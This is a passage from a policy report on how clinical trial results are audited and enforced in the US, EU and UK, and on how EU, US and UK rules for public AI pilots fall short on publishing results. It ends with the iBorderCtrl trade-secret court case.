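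Plans take time to write, and Brodeur and colleagues worry that the work falls hardest on people with few resources. A small council would find it harder than a university. They mention a proposal in which researchers publish a short report that only fills in the plan, and put anything else they learned in a separate paper. This would limit the burden and suit a public pilot well. A council officer could write the short report directly from the plan, and someone at the funder could check it against the registered version in an afternoon.

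## Compliance audits of clinical trial registries

Checking a sponsor's report is possible only if the sponsor submits one. Medicine has the most experience in finding out whether sponsors do. Several groups have measured compliance with the 2007 US law on reporting results and the later European rules. A compliance audit counts how many of the trials due to report did so, and how many of those reported on time.

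### How an audit works

Auditors begin with a trial registry, because it lists trials whether or not they ever produced results. They then take four steps.

1. They decide which trials the rule covers, since most rules exempt some kinds.
2. They calculate each trial's due date, usually a year after it finished plus any extension the regulator allowed.
3. They look for results, either in the registry alone or in journals as well.
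4. They class each trial as reported on time, reported late, missing, not yet due or exempt.

In the first two steps, the auditors determine the denominator, the number of trials they divide by. Suppose a funder has paid for 100 completed trials. The rule exempts 30, though 6 of those reported anyway. Of the other 70, 10 finished less than a year ago and 5 have extensions, and none of these 15 has reported yet. That leaves 55 trials that are due, of which 33 reported on time, 11 reported late and 11 never reported.

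| Trials counted | Number | With results | Reporting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All finished trials | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Trials the rule covers | 70 | 44 | 63% |
| Covered trials that finished over a year ago | 60 | 44 | 73% |
| Covered trials that are due after extensions | 55 | 44 | 80% |

Only the last row measures how well sponsors followed the rule, and it counts late reports as successes. If only the 33 trials that reported on time are counted, the rate is 60 per cent. A critic of the funder could quote 50 per cent and the funder 80, and both figures would be calculated correctly.

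An audit's findings can depend heavily on which reporting standard it applies. According to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*, 1,468 of the universities' finished trials, about 90 per cent of those in the study, had no summary results on the US registry in October 2020. But only four of the trials due to report results came under the US reporting law. The universities were therefore falling far short of the World Health Organization's advice to report results from every trial within a year, while hardly breaking the law. Four may be an undercount, because the tracking tool did not yet reflect a federal court's ruling in February 2020 that the law also applied to trials from 2007 to 2017.

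Reporting rates also depend on the time limit. *Evaluation of Oncology Trial Results Reporting Over a 10-Year Period* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) covered 12,240 cancer trials that had ended by September 2017. By early 2021, 61 per cent had reported somewhere, but only 28 per cent had reported within two years of finishing. In the study of California universities, the share that had reported rose from 58 per cent after two years to 81 per cent after five.

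Liu and colleagues also show why auditors should search both the registry and the journals. Each held results for just under 40 per cent of the cancer trials, and many trials had reported in only one of them. Of the trials that stopped early and reported results, 70 per cent did so only on the registry. Public AI pilots often stop early, as the British closures show, so an audit that searched only journals would probably miss most of the results their sponsors had disclosed.

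### Who must report in the United States

The 2007 law applies to "applicable clinical trials". Broadly, these are trials that test an FDA-regulated drug, biological product or medical device against a control and have a link to the United States, such as one American site. Phase 1 trials, which are mostly small first tests of safety, are exempt, as are small feasibility studies of devices. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains the term in detail.

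The law therefore covers an AI pilot only if the software is a regulated device and the pilot measures health outcomes. It would not cover a benefit office's fraud-scoring tool.

The "responsible party", either the sponsor or a lead researcher the sponsor has designated, must register the trial and report its results. Registration is due no later than 21 days after the first participant enrols, so it can happen after enrolment begins. Results are due within a year of the primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data for the main outcome. A sponsor still seeking approval for the product can delay reporting for up to two more years. Sponsors can also request an extension for good cause, such as a natural disaster, or a waiver in extraordinary circumstances.

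The FDA can fine violators up to $10,000 a day until they correct the problem, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*. It first sends a warning called a pre-notice, then a formal notice of noncompliance, which gives the responsible party 30 days to act. A sponsor that remained noncompliant for a year after those 30 days could owe up to $3.65 million.

Under a wider policy, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, asks for results from every clinical trial it funds, including phase 1 trials and trials of procedures or behaviour changes. Applicants must submit a reporting plan, which becomes a condition of the award. Federal rules define a clinical trial as a study that assigns people in advance to an intervention to see how it affects their health. An NIH-funded study that assigned patients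 to AI-assisted care would fit that definition even if the FDA did not regulate the software.

### Which sponsors fell behind

In 2018 Goldacre and colleagues audited the EU's register of drug trials, where sponsors were supposed to post results within a year of a trial's end. Kelland (2018) reported for Reuters that almost half of the trials had breached the rule. Most of the big drug companies were close to complying, unlike most major academic institutions. Citeline's *Pharma ‘Doing The Right Thing By Patients,’ Major Trial Transparency Study Finds* gives the number of trials as 7,274.

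Non-commercial sponsors also seemed to report less often in He and colleagues' count of AI trials. Large companies employ people to meet regulators' deadlines, but a university researcher may have moved on to other work after the grant ended.

Publicly funded trials can have relatively high reporting rates. Among the 12,240 cancer trials, 69 per cent of those with NIH funding had reported results, compared with 65 per cent of those with industry funding and 52 per cent of those funded by other academic or non-profit organisations. Liu and colleagues link the NIH's higher rate to its reporting policy. They also found that the share of trials reporting within two years rose from 5 per cent for those that ended in or before 2007 to 39 per cent for those that ended in 2017.

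The NIH figure was worse in a random sample of 400 US trials described on Bruckner's site TranspariMED (2023), where 40 per cent of the NIH-funded trials had no public results more than three years after they ended. The researchers did not separate trials that were legally required to report from those that were not, so the figure shows how much evidence is missing but is a poor measure of compliance.

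### The audit of trials that the NIH paid for

The audit in *The National Institutes of Health Did Not Ensure That All Clinical Trial Results…* (2022) is a closer parallel to a publicly funded AI pilot. The HHS Office of Inspector General, which audits the US health department from within, examined all 72 NIH-funded trials whose results were due in 2019 or 2020. NIH scientists ran half of them, and universities, hospitals and other outside institutions ran the rest.

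| Results | Run by NIH scientists | Run by outside institutions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Late | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Missing | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| All trials | 36 | 36 | 72 |

When the auditors checked again in February 2022, 14 of the 25 missing trials had reported and another had been withdrawn because it never recruited anyone. The auditors could therefore have given the reporting rate for this small group of trials as 49 per cent (on time), 65 per cent (by the first check, in early 2021) or 86 per cent (by the second check, excluding the withdrawn trial).

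The two halves of the table differ because the NIH treated its own scientists and outside institutions differently. Its own scientists got reminders starting about six months before the deadline, and 15 of the 16 who reported late or never reported got a notice of noncompliance. Outside institutions got no advance reminder, and only 1 of the 21 that broke the rule got a notice from the responsible NIH office. Reminders and notices seem to have prevented trials from going entirely unreported, but they didn't get results in on time. The groups are small, though, and the NIH has more influence over its own employees than over a university.

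The NIH also did not use its much stronger power to withhold funding. Federal law requires an agency to verify that a grantee has submitted all required results before releasing the rest of a grant or awarding the grantee a new one. If results are missing, the grantee has 30 days to submit them. An NIH official told the auditors that the office did not withhold money because doing so would halt funding to an entire institution. Of the 37 responsible parties that broke the rules, 21 started a new NIH-funded trial before submitting the missing results.

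Some researchers complained that the registry's system was hard to use, that its format differed from the one in their grant proposals, and that new entries could overwrite old ones.

The NIH accepted the auditors' recommendations. In January 2022 it issued a policy for its own scientists, with penalties ranging from a letter of reprimand to dismissal, and it later told the auditors that all of those scientists with results due had since reported. For outside institutions, it described automatic checks of annual progress reports, with the next year's funding withheld until the grantee fixes any problem. These accounts come from the NIH itself and cover only the first months of the new arrangements.

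### FDA notices without fines

At the end of 2018, campaigners expected enforcement to begin soon. TranspariMED's *French health groups challenge public funders INSERM and CNRS* (2018) reported that the FDA was finally preparing to impose fines and that the NIH would stop giving grants to researchers who failed to report.

The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* list of formal notices begins in April 2021. By July 2026 it named eight responsible parties: five companies, a foundation and two individual doctors. It listed no fines. For six of the parties, it recorded a response letter dated three and a half to ten months after the notice.

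Pre-notices were more common but still rare. The FDA issued 232 between 2013 and April 2026, according to *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026). It published them only after a health campaign group, Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, petitioned it to. Pink Sheet's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reports that the FDA agreed to list the pre-notices but refused the group's other request, to levy fines, saying that enforcement was at its discretion.

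In a broader effort, the FDA wrote on 30 March 2026 to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, some of them publicly funded. The FDA reported in a news release that 29.6 per cent of the studies "highly likely" to have a duty to report had submitted no results. The denominator was narrow and fair, since it included only interventional studies of FDA-regulated products that had a US link and were past their deadline, and excluded phase 1 and device feasibility studies. King & Spalding point out that the FDA did not disclose which years it had examined. The other 70 per cent include trials that reported late, so the on-time rate must be lower.

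The formal system had done little compared with the mailing. The FDA had sent an average of about 18 pre-notices a year since 2013, and at that rate it would need more than 120 years to send one to each of the 2,200.

Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, blamed companies that were "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results" to protect their share price. Wicks and Clissold, who write for a blog about FDA law, say that most failures they see come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over whose job it is to report, and that sometimes the original sponsor no longer exists. The NIH audit supports them to some extent, since the universities and government scientists it covered had no share price to protect. But neglect can still distort the evidence. The survey researchers whom Franco and colleagues emailed were not hiding anything either, but the results they didn't write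 up were the null ones.

Makary had left the post by June 2026, according to Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026). The FDA continued to pursue the matter, again sending letters rather than imposing fines. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting* (Russo, 2026) describes the letters it sent in October to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex.

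### Two figures for the EU's new register

Since 2022, an EU law that replaced earlier guidelines has required sponsors of drug trials to post results on a new register, CTIS, within 12 months of a trial's end. The first audit of compliance with the law appeared in spring 2026. Bruckner reports in *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* that of the first 234 trials due, 116 had reported on time, 20 had reported late and 98 (42 per cent) had made no substantive results public. Bruckner led the study and founded TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial reporting.

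The team found 47 documents on the register that sponsors had labelled as results but that were not substantive, because they did not give data for all the main outcomes, did not state how many people had taken part, or both. In some cases the team could not tell whether the trial had recruited anyone. Nobody at the regulators had checked the files. An automated audit that only looked for an uploaded document would have counted all 47 as results.

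In June, 20 health groups wrote to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which runs the register. The EMA replied in July, in its *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026), that the register would now email reminders to sponsors and that regulators could track overdue results by country. It also explained that member states supervise trials, so about thirty national regulators, not the EMA, have the power to punish sponsors. One of those regulators had told TranspariMED that it could not identify which results were overdue.

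Bruckner (2026) reports in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* that by November the EMA was publishing quarterly figures for the share of due trials with missing results, and that the latest figure was below 10 per cent, far lower than the earlier 42 per cent. Some of the drop may be real, since sponsors had several more months and many more reminders. The EMA can also see which sponsors have extensions, which outsiders can't, and Bruckner suggests this is why a third count, by a team in Poland, disagrees with the EMA's. The EMA also does not appear to check whether the files contain the required data. Without a breakdown, nobody can say how much each of these factors contributes to the drop.

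### The UK's 2026 law

Until 2026, a sponsor in the UK who failed to register a drug trial or publish its results broke official policy, but that alone was not an offence, as Jones Day's *UK clinical trials enter a new regulatory era* (2026) explains. The policy covered every clinical trial, yet for two thirds of the studies that finished in 2023, sponsors had either not published results on a public registry or not told the regulator that they had.

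New regulations came into force on 28 April 2026. *Clinical trials regulations* (Collett, 2026), a guide from the Health Research Authority, sets out the deadlines. Sponsors must register a trial before the first participant consents or within 90 days of approval, whichever is sooner. They must publish a summary of results in the same registry within 12 months of the trial's end, and offer participants a plain-language version. Failing to register or publish the summary on time is an offence, and the medicines regulator can issue infringement notices and prosecute. It can also refuse to approve new trials from a sponsor that has not corrected earlier failures.

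Sponsors can ask to defer publication, usually in steps of 30 months up to ten years. The Health Research Authority's *Research transparency requirements for clinical trials* adds that in rare cases they can get a waiver on national security grounds. A police force that wanted to delay the results of an AI trial would probably ask for something similar, and a fixed maximum is better than an indefinite exemption.

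The law covers only trials of medicines, so it does not apply to a hospital testing triage software. It is also too early to tell whether the law works, because the duty to publish applies to trials that end on or after 28 April 2026, and the first legal deadline for results is 28 April 2027.

The one-year reporting period also starts later in the UK, at the end of the whole trial, than in the US, where it starts at the last measurement of the main outcome. If a trial followed patients for five years after that measurement, its American deadline would come five years before its British one.

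### Naming the sponsors who don't report

Regulators have rarely fined sponsors, so most of the pressure on them has come from publicity. The University of Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science runs a website, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, that downloads the American registry's records, identifies overdue trials and ranks the sponsors. The institute does this because the FDA doesn't publicly track compliance. The website's data was still being updated about once a week in November 2026.

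Goldacre's team launched a similar tracker for the EU register alongside its 2018 audit. The share of due trials with results on the register rose from 50 per cent in 2018 to 84 per cent in late 2022. The tracker probably helped, but regulators were acting at the same time. RAPS's *EU regulators start actively prompting trial sponsors to make results public* describes six national agencies that contacted sponsors about old trials and four that did little or nothing. TranspariMED called the effects of contacting sponsors "remarkably successful". No study cited here compares sponsors that appeared in a ranking with sponsors that did not.

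The timing of uploads sometimes suggests that an audit prompted them. Bruckner recounts that the cancer hospital Centre Léon Bérard uploaded several sets of results in the weeks after TranspariMED published a report on French institutions. But the hospital had announced its intention to do so before the report came out. It may have acted because it knew the report was coming, or it may have been planning to upload the results anyway.

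Rankings probably work best on large institutions with a reputation to lose. TranspariMED's *French government report calls for new law* says that most large American sponsors now post required results quickly, even though the FDA has been slow to enforce the law. The FDA's own figures are consistent with this. The 2,200 recipients of its messages had about 3,000 trials between them, or roughly 1.4 each, so the missing results are spread over many sponsors, most of which would never appear near the top of a table of the worst offenders. Public AI pilots would be spread in much the same way, with hundreds of councils, hospitals and police forces running one or two each.

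### Rules for publicly funded AI trials

Sponsors with only one or two trials first need someone who knows that reporting the results is their job. Goldacre (2015), in *How to Get All Trials Reported*, argued for individual accountability alongside audits and better data, and in most of the failures that Wicks and Clissold describe, nobody was clearly responsible. For an AI pilot, the registration should name a person at the public body and the post that takes over the duty if that person leaves. It should not rely on the vendor, which could close or leave the country before the results are due.

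The registry should calculate the due date and show it on the public entry from the first day. The inspector general describes the American deadline as running from the estimated or the actual completion date, whichever is earlier, so a sponsor can't delay it by leaving a trial marked as unfinished. The registry should also show the new date and the reason for any extension. The EU figures would be much easier to reconcile if extensions were public.

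Reminders cost little and should start months before the deadline, as they did for the NIH's own scientists. Those scientists were still late in 11 of 36 cases, so a further step is needed when reminders fail. Bruckner notes that the EMA's reminders do not seem to lead to anything stronger, such as a formal warning letter. A registry could automatically add every overdue trial to a public list, with the sponsor's name and the number of days overdue. The FDA's list, by contrast, depends on officials choosing whom to pursue, and they chose eight in more than five years.

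A quick check of the content is also necessary, because a file labelled "results" may not contain any. Staff at the US National Library of Medicine review each submission for errors before they post it, and in the NIH audit they posted results within 14 days on average. A form with required fields for the number of cases, the main outcome and the harms would replace much of this checking, if it is easier to use than the one American researchers complained about.

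The last step is a financial penalty. TranspariMED has reported that a French ministry cut funding to researchers who failed to register and report their trials, after a working group set up by the French Ministry of Research (2025) urged funders and sponsors to ensure that all results were posted. The penalty should be small enough that funders are willing to impose it. In the US, the NIH could have stopped a university's grants but never wanted to, because hundreds of unrelated projects might have suffered for one missing report. A funder could instead withhold part of the trial's own grant until the results are online. The first phase of the NHS award paid up to £150,000, and a tenth of that would be £15,000, which is enough to make a small company finish the paperwork.

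This would not work for a pilot that a department runs and funds itself, or for a system that a vendor lends for free. For those, the British power to refuse a defaulter's next trial is the better model. Whoever approves new AI projects in a department or police force could check the public list first and refuse the next pilot until the results of the last one are published.

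## Existing disclosure rules for public AI pilots and how well they are followed

A funder can refuse to fund a council's next pilot over missing results only if the council had a duty to report results from the last one. The law imposes such a duty on drug trials. Several rules for AI pilots look similar, but most require only that an official receive a report or that an agency add a name to a list.

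### Real-world tests under the EU AI Act

The EU has the most detailed procedure. A provider (the company or public body that develops an AI system) may test a high-risk system on real people before putting it on the market if it follows Article 60 of the AI Act. *Article 60*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, gives the text as amended in July 2026. The main steps are these.

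1. The provider writes a testing plan that covers the objectives, method, places, people, duration and monitoring.
2. It sends the plan to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products on sale. If the regulator does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence.
3. It registers the test, which gets an identification number valid across the EU.
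4. It obtains the participants' informed consent and runs the test for no more than six months, or twelve if it explains to the regulator why it needs longer.
5. It tells the regulator about any suspension or termination and about the "final outcomes".

The provider has to register the test and report its final outcomes to an authority, but it doesn't have to publish them. Article 60 doesn't define "final outcomes" or set a deadline or format for reporting them, so a provider could argue that one sentence is enough. Member states must set penalties for breaches of the Act, so a regulator could presumably punish a provider that reported nothing, but it would have more trouble punishing one that reported very little.

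The registration is thin too. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex IX* lists the five items that a provider must submit and keep up to date:

- the identification number
- the names and contact details of the provider and of the organisations using the system in the test
- a brief description of the system and its purpose
- a summary of the testing plan's main characteristics
- information on any suspension or termination

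None of these is a result, and the planned main outcome will appear only if the provider chooses to include it in the summary of the plan. Even then, it could be as vague as the "health outcomes" that some economists registered.

The public will not normally see any of the five items. Under Article 71(4), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 71*, only the Commission and the market surveillance authorities can see test registrations, unless the provider agrees to make them public. The rest of the database is mostly public, including the entries public authorities must make about high-risk systems in routine use. An outsider will therefore be able to learn that a benefit office uses a scoring tool, but not whether it tested that tool first or tested and dropped others.

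This secrecy seems to serve little purpose. In most tests every participant has given informed consent, so the test's existence is hardly confidential. Companies may want to keep unreleased products from competitors, but drug companies face the same problem and their trial registrations are public. Publishing each test's identification number would also help outside researchers, who have traced AI trials in health care by searching journals for registration numbers.

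The provider, not the hospital that hosts the test or the ministry that pays for it, decides whether to make an entry public. But when a department builds its own tool, it is the provider, so it could make all its entries public without a change in the law.

Tests in law enforcement, migration and border control go into a secure non-public section of the database. Article 71 leaves it unclear whether an entry there could be made public with the provider's consent. Police can also test a system without people's consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. The test must then not harm those people, and the provider must delete their personal data afterwards. They may never learn about the test, and nobody can reanalyse the records later. The summary figures are then the only lasting evidence, and under the Act they go only to a regulator.

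A test limited to twelve months may be long enough to count false alarms, but the Swedish breast screening trial needed longer to count interval cancers.

The procedure used to cover only the uses listed in Annex III, such as benefits and policing. The July amendments extended it to AI in many products that have their own EU safety laws, including medical devices. For another group of products, including aircraft, vehicles and machinery, a new Article 60a lets each member state write its own testing rules, which must include a testing plan and the report on final outcomes. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amending regulation, shows that Article 60a applies most of Article 60 but omits the clause on registration. If a city let a company test driverless buses under such rules, the EU database might have no record of the test, even in the part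 that only officials can read.

### When the EU rules apply

The amendments changed some dates but not others. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives most of the dates in the table. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions* confirms the date for Article 60.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
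| Real-world testing under Article 60 | 2 August 2026 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox available to each member state | 2 August 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| Requirements for high-risk systems listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance by older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

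Henning (2026), in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, reported for the news site Euractiv that the Commission will not set up the database until the second half of 2027. Article 60 already makes registration a condition of testing, so a provider that wants to start a test today has to register it in a database that doesn't exist yet, and the article offers no substitute. Henning found the same mismatch for high-risk systems in general, because the amendments postponed most of the high-risk rules but not the article containing the duty to register.

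Few providers may run into this problem for now. An Article 60 test is meant to check whether a system meets the Act's requirements, which don't apply to Annex III systems until December 2027. Until then, a vendor can sell the system to a benefit office and call the first few months a pilot, without a testing plan, registration or report. If the vendor sells the system before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design afterwards, the system doesn't have to meet the high-risk rules until the 2030 deadline for public authorities. The technical standards are also late. The European Parliamentary Research Service notes that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that the first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, came out in October 2026.

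It is too early to know whether providers will follow Article 60. Outsiders may never find out, because the list of tests that were due to report will not be public. The Commission could fix this without naming any products by publishing each year how many registered tests have ended and how many of those have had their outcomes reach a regulator.

### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator supervises and advises companies while they develop and test a product for a limited time. Companies join voluntarily and agree on a plan with the regulator beforehand. The tests can involve real people.

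*Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* requires the regulator to write an exit report when a company leaves a sandbox, describing the activities and "the related results and learning outcomes". This is close to what supporters of disclosure want, and because a public body writes the report, there is less temptation to present a failure as a success. But the report becomes public only if the company and the regulator both explicitly agree, and even the Commission needs the company's agreement to read it.

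A company can submit its exit report as evidence that its product complies with the Act. The authorities that check compliance must take the report "positively into account" and speed up their work to a reasonable extent. A company that follows the plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith is also protected from fines under the Act. In return for these benefits, the EU could reasonably have required a public summary. As things stand, a company can show a good exit report to every hospital in Europe and keep a bad one private, which is the same selective reporting that distorted the evidence on antidepressants.

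Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires regulators to post online an annual report on each sandbox, or an abstract of it, covering progress, incidents and lessons learned. The report doesn't have to name the products or give results for each one. The first report is due a year after a sandbox opens, which would be August 2028 for a sandbox that opens on the August 2027 deadline. The Commission's AI Office must also publish a list of sandboxes, but the article doesn't require a list of the companies in them.

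EU member states were slow to set up regulatory sandboxes for AI. Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes* cites a count from August 2025, a year before the original deadline, when only Spain had one running. Five countries were setting one up, four had said they would, and 16 had not communicated any plans. The count leaves one of the 27 member states unaccounted for. Legislators then extended the deadline by a year.

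Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. By December, the Spanish authority had published guidelines, based on that experience, to help other companies comply with the Act. A hospital or ministry that wants to buy one of the 12 systems would still need that system's exit report.

Marcelin also warns that companies might choose the countries with the least demanding sandboxes. He is writing about enforcement in general, but the same could happen with disclosure. If one country required exit reports to be published and its neighbour did not, a company unsure of its product would have a good reason to apply in the neighbouring country. An EU-wide rule would prevent this.

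### Pilots in the American memorandum

Vought's memorandum to American federal agencies exempts pilots from its minimum safeguards on four conditions. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration. The agency's chief AI officer must certify that it can go ahead, and the agency must keep a central record of these certifications. People who might interact with the AI must be able to opt in and out "when possible". The agency must still apply the safeguards "where practicable".

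The exemption matters for disclosure because the safeguards it waives would produce most of the evidence. They include testing before deployment, an assessment that supports the expected benefits with specific measures or qualitative analysis, a review by someone in the agency who did not work on the system, and continued monitoring. An exempt pilot may produce none of the resulting documents. The memorandum also does not define "limited", though a six-month trial in one office would surely qualify and WISeR should not.

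The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies that waive a safeguard for a particular system to publish a summary of each waiver and the reasons for it by 3 April 2026. Pilots are already exempt from the safeguards and need no waiver, so an agency that skips all of them for a pilot seems not to have to explain this publicly. The memorandum also calls for summaries of "determinations", which might arguably include the certifications of pilots, but the guidance requires only summaries of waivers.

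Vought tells agencies to reuse one another's assessments of how well AI performs. This could keep an agency from repeating a failed pilot, but it doesn't help city governments or the people the system was tested on.

### The American inventories

Federal agencies must also post a list of their AI uses online every year, and this list must include pilots. For the 2025 inventory, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to include uses in development, in pilot, in full use and retired, and to publish it by 28 January 2026. Agencies can report twenty common uses, such as transcribing meetings or sorting email, collectively unless a use is high-impact.

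A pilot's entry has up to 23 fields, including the problem the AI is meant to solve, its expected benefits, its outputs, the vendor and the start date. One field is for a description of any data used to evaluate the system, but none is for the evaluation's findings or the pilot's end date. High-impact systems in full use have nine more fields about risk, such as whether testing took place and whether people can appeal. A complete entry for a failed system would therefore list its expected benefits but not whether it achieved them. The Dutch register's page on Smart Check has the same gap.

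Pilots can also disappear from the inventory, or never enter it. An agency that stops using a system must mark it as retired in the next inventory and may omit it after that. For example, if a pilot appears in the 2025 inventory and ends in the summer of 2026, the agency should list it as retired in the 2026 inventory, but need not give a reason, and may omit it in 2027. If the agency does not keep its old inventories online, the pilot then disappears from the public record.

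A short pilot may be even harder to find. The 2025 guidance defines a retired use as one that the agency reported the year before. Suppose an agency decides in January to try a fraud detector and runs it from February to May. The project begins after one inventory and ends before the next. The agency never reported it, so it does not count as retired, and nothing obliges the agency to list it. Updating public lists during the year would catch such a pilot, but agencies are only encouraged to do this, not required to.

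Comparing the files from one year to the next would be an easy way to count abandoned pilots, because each use has an identification number that agencies must not reassign. But the guidance lets agencies remove the number from the public version, so an outsider would have to match entries by name, and a project's name may well change when it moves from pilot to full use.

The rules on secrecy are better. Agencies can withhold an entry only on legal grounds, such as the exemptions in the freedom of information law. If they can't release one detail, they must still publish the rest. The guidance forbids withholding an entry to hide inefficiency or "prevent embarrassment". An agency that waives safeguards for systems it keeps off the public list must still publish the number of those systems and the number of safeguards waived for each. The EU could adopt this idea for police tests, since a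 count would show auditors how many results are missing without revealing anything to suspects.

Large areas of public spending fall outside the inventories. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to list individual uses, and agencies can mostly leave out AI used in research, unless the research is meant to produce a tool for an agency. The memorandum applies only to federal agencies, so the New York police did not have to list their weapon scanners. Vought adds in a footnote that the memorandum "does not create rights or obligations for the public", so a campaign group could not rely on it alone to make an agency report a pilot. The group would have to file a records request, as EFF did over WISeR.

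### The British registry and the lists of AI systems

The UK's Evaluation Registry comes closer to a rule requiring disclosure of results, because central government departments must enter their evaluations in it. A reader can therefore find out that a pilot took place and what happened in it.

However, the duty applies only if there is an evaluation, so a department that tries a tool for three months and drops it without a formal evaluation has nothing to enter in the registry. The public would learn about A-cubed and Aigent, the two abandoned welfare tools, from the registry only if the Department for Work and Pensions had formally evaluated them. An official who expects bad results can also avoid disclosure by not commissioning an evaluation. A rule that applied to pilots would close this gap by requiring at least a short entry explaining why the pilot was stopped.

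The registry also leaves out arm's-length bodies, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. NHS England was one when it ran its AI award, so the registry did not cover the award's unpublished evaluations. Councils and police forces are excluded too, though they run many of the pilots that affect people most directly. Departments can also withhold anything exempt under freedom of information law, which may include material that a vendor considers commercially sensitive.

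The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard lists tools, not trials, and departments file under government policy rather than an act of Parliament. Tools that Public Law Project uncovered through information requests suggest the list is incomplete. Scotland has its own AI register. Australian federal agencies publish more general transparency statements, each describing the agency's approach to AI rather than a particular trial.

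Such lists are useful to someone who wants to know whether a computer was used in a decision about them, but much less useful to a council choosing fraud software.

### Which rules require results

The table sets these rules against the four duties.

| Rule | Registration before the start | Report to an authority | Public results | Data or code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU real-world test (Article 60) | Yes, but closed to the public unless the provider agrees | Yes, "final outcomes" | No | No |
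| EU sandbox (Article 57) | No public entry for each test | Yes, an exit report by the regulator | Only if company and regulator agree | No |
| US memorandum and inventories | No, a yearly list that short pilots can miss | Yes, but without results | No | Code, where practicable |
| UK Evaluation Registry | No duty to register the pilot itself | No separate report | Yes, if a department formally evaluated the pilot | No |
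| UK, Scottish and Dutch AI registers | No, they list systems | No | No | No |

Only the British registry requires results to be published, and it covers the fewest of the bodies that run high-stakes pilots. In the EU, a regulator will hold the results, but publication depends on the company with the most to lose from it. The American inventories and the AI registers record little more than the existence of each system.

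Some of the gaps can be closed without a new law. A European ministry that pays for a test could require the provider, as a condition of the grant, to consent to a public registration and, for a sandbox, to publication of the exit report. The regulator would still have to agree to publication, but a public body would find it awkward to refuse once the company had agreed. Article 60 requires the provider to sign an agreement on responsibilities with any hospital or agency taking part in the test. The hospital or agency could ask for a clause requiring either itself or the provider to publish the main figures by a set date.

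In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget issues the instructions for the inventories. It could add three fields for each pilot's end date, main result and reason for stopping, and require agencies to list every pilot that ran at any time during the year. These changes would add perhaps an hour's work to each entry, provided the agency had already measured the pilot's results.

These steps rely on a funder or official who wants the results made public. Grant conditions would not reach free loans, and a vendor in a strong position can refuse the clause and take its product to a less demanding hospital. Vendors that refuse usually argue that the results, or the details needed to understand them, are trade secrets.

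## The trade-secret objection in court rulings and economic research

Vendors have a reasonable case for refusing a publication clause. A pilot shows a public body how the product behaves on real cases, including the ones it gets wrong. If the results are published, a rival can learn at no cost which approach failed and quote the worst figure in its sales pitch. A drug company that publishes a disappointing trial usually still has a patent on the molecule, whereas AI companies rely more on secrecy. Vendors that expect to lose from publication will test with private clients or not test at all, and the public will know less than before.

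EU procurement law supports part of this argument. In the Antea Polska judgment, which the procurement law scholar Sanchez-Graells discusses, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, accepted that public buyers should not release information that could distort competition in a current or later tender. A bidder that expects its rivals to read its methods may well keep its best ideas to itself.

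The objection combines a legal claim that pilot results are confidential with a prediction that vendors will stay away if public bodies publish them. The closest court case on the legal claim concerns an AI system.

### A lie detector for the EU border

iBorderCtrl was a project on automated border checks that the EU funded through its Horizon 2020 research programme for three years from September 2016. Karathanasis, in *EU iBorderCtrl*, describes the idea. A traveller would answer questions about luggage or length of stay in front of a camera, and software would judge from facial expressions whether the answers were true. Border guards would then check anyone with a bad score more thoroughly. Patrick Breyer's *iBorderCtrl*, a page by the German digital rights activist who took the case to court, puts the EU's contribution at €4.5 million.

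The grant came from the European Research Executive Agency (REA), which described the project as a test of new technologies in controlled scenarios, with no aim of building a working system for real customers. REA told the court that only border guards and project staff could take part in the pilot, and Breyer submitted web pages to contradict this.

In November 2018 Breyer asked for the documents on the project's authorisation and those that the consortium, a group of companies and universities, had produced during the project. REA identified 15 consortium documents, one of which was already public. By January 2019 it had released parts of three others and refused the remaining 11 entirely, but had not ruled on the authorisation documents. The agency argued that publication would show rivals the consortium's weak points before a tender, let them copy its methods, put off investors and damage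 reputations.

Breyer sued in March 2019. The General Court, the EU's lower court, ruled in December 2021 in *Sentenza del Tribunale (Decima Sezione)* (2021). The judges had read the confidential versions and went through the documents one by one.

| Documents | What the agency could keep secret | What it could not withhold as commercially sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Two ethics reports and a legal review | Analysis specific to the project, including profiling, stigma, and false positives and negatives | General sections on EU border policy, the law and the ethics of automated lie detection |
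| Requirements and system design | Technical solutions and the system's architecture | Border procedures in member states, and an overview of existing technology |
| Report on data collection devices | Advice on which technologies to choose | Descriptions of products already on the market |
| Two communication plans | Strategy towards commercial partners | Plans to promote the project to everyone else |
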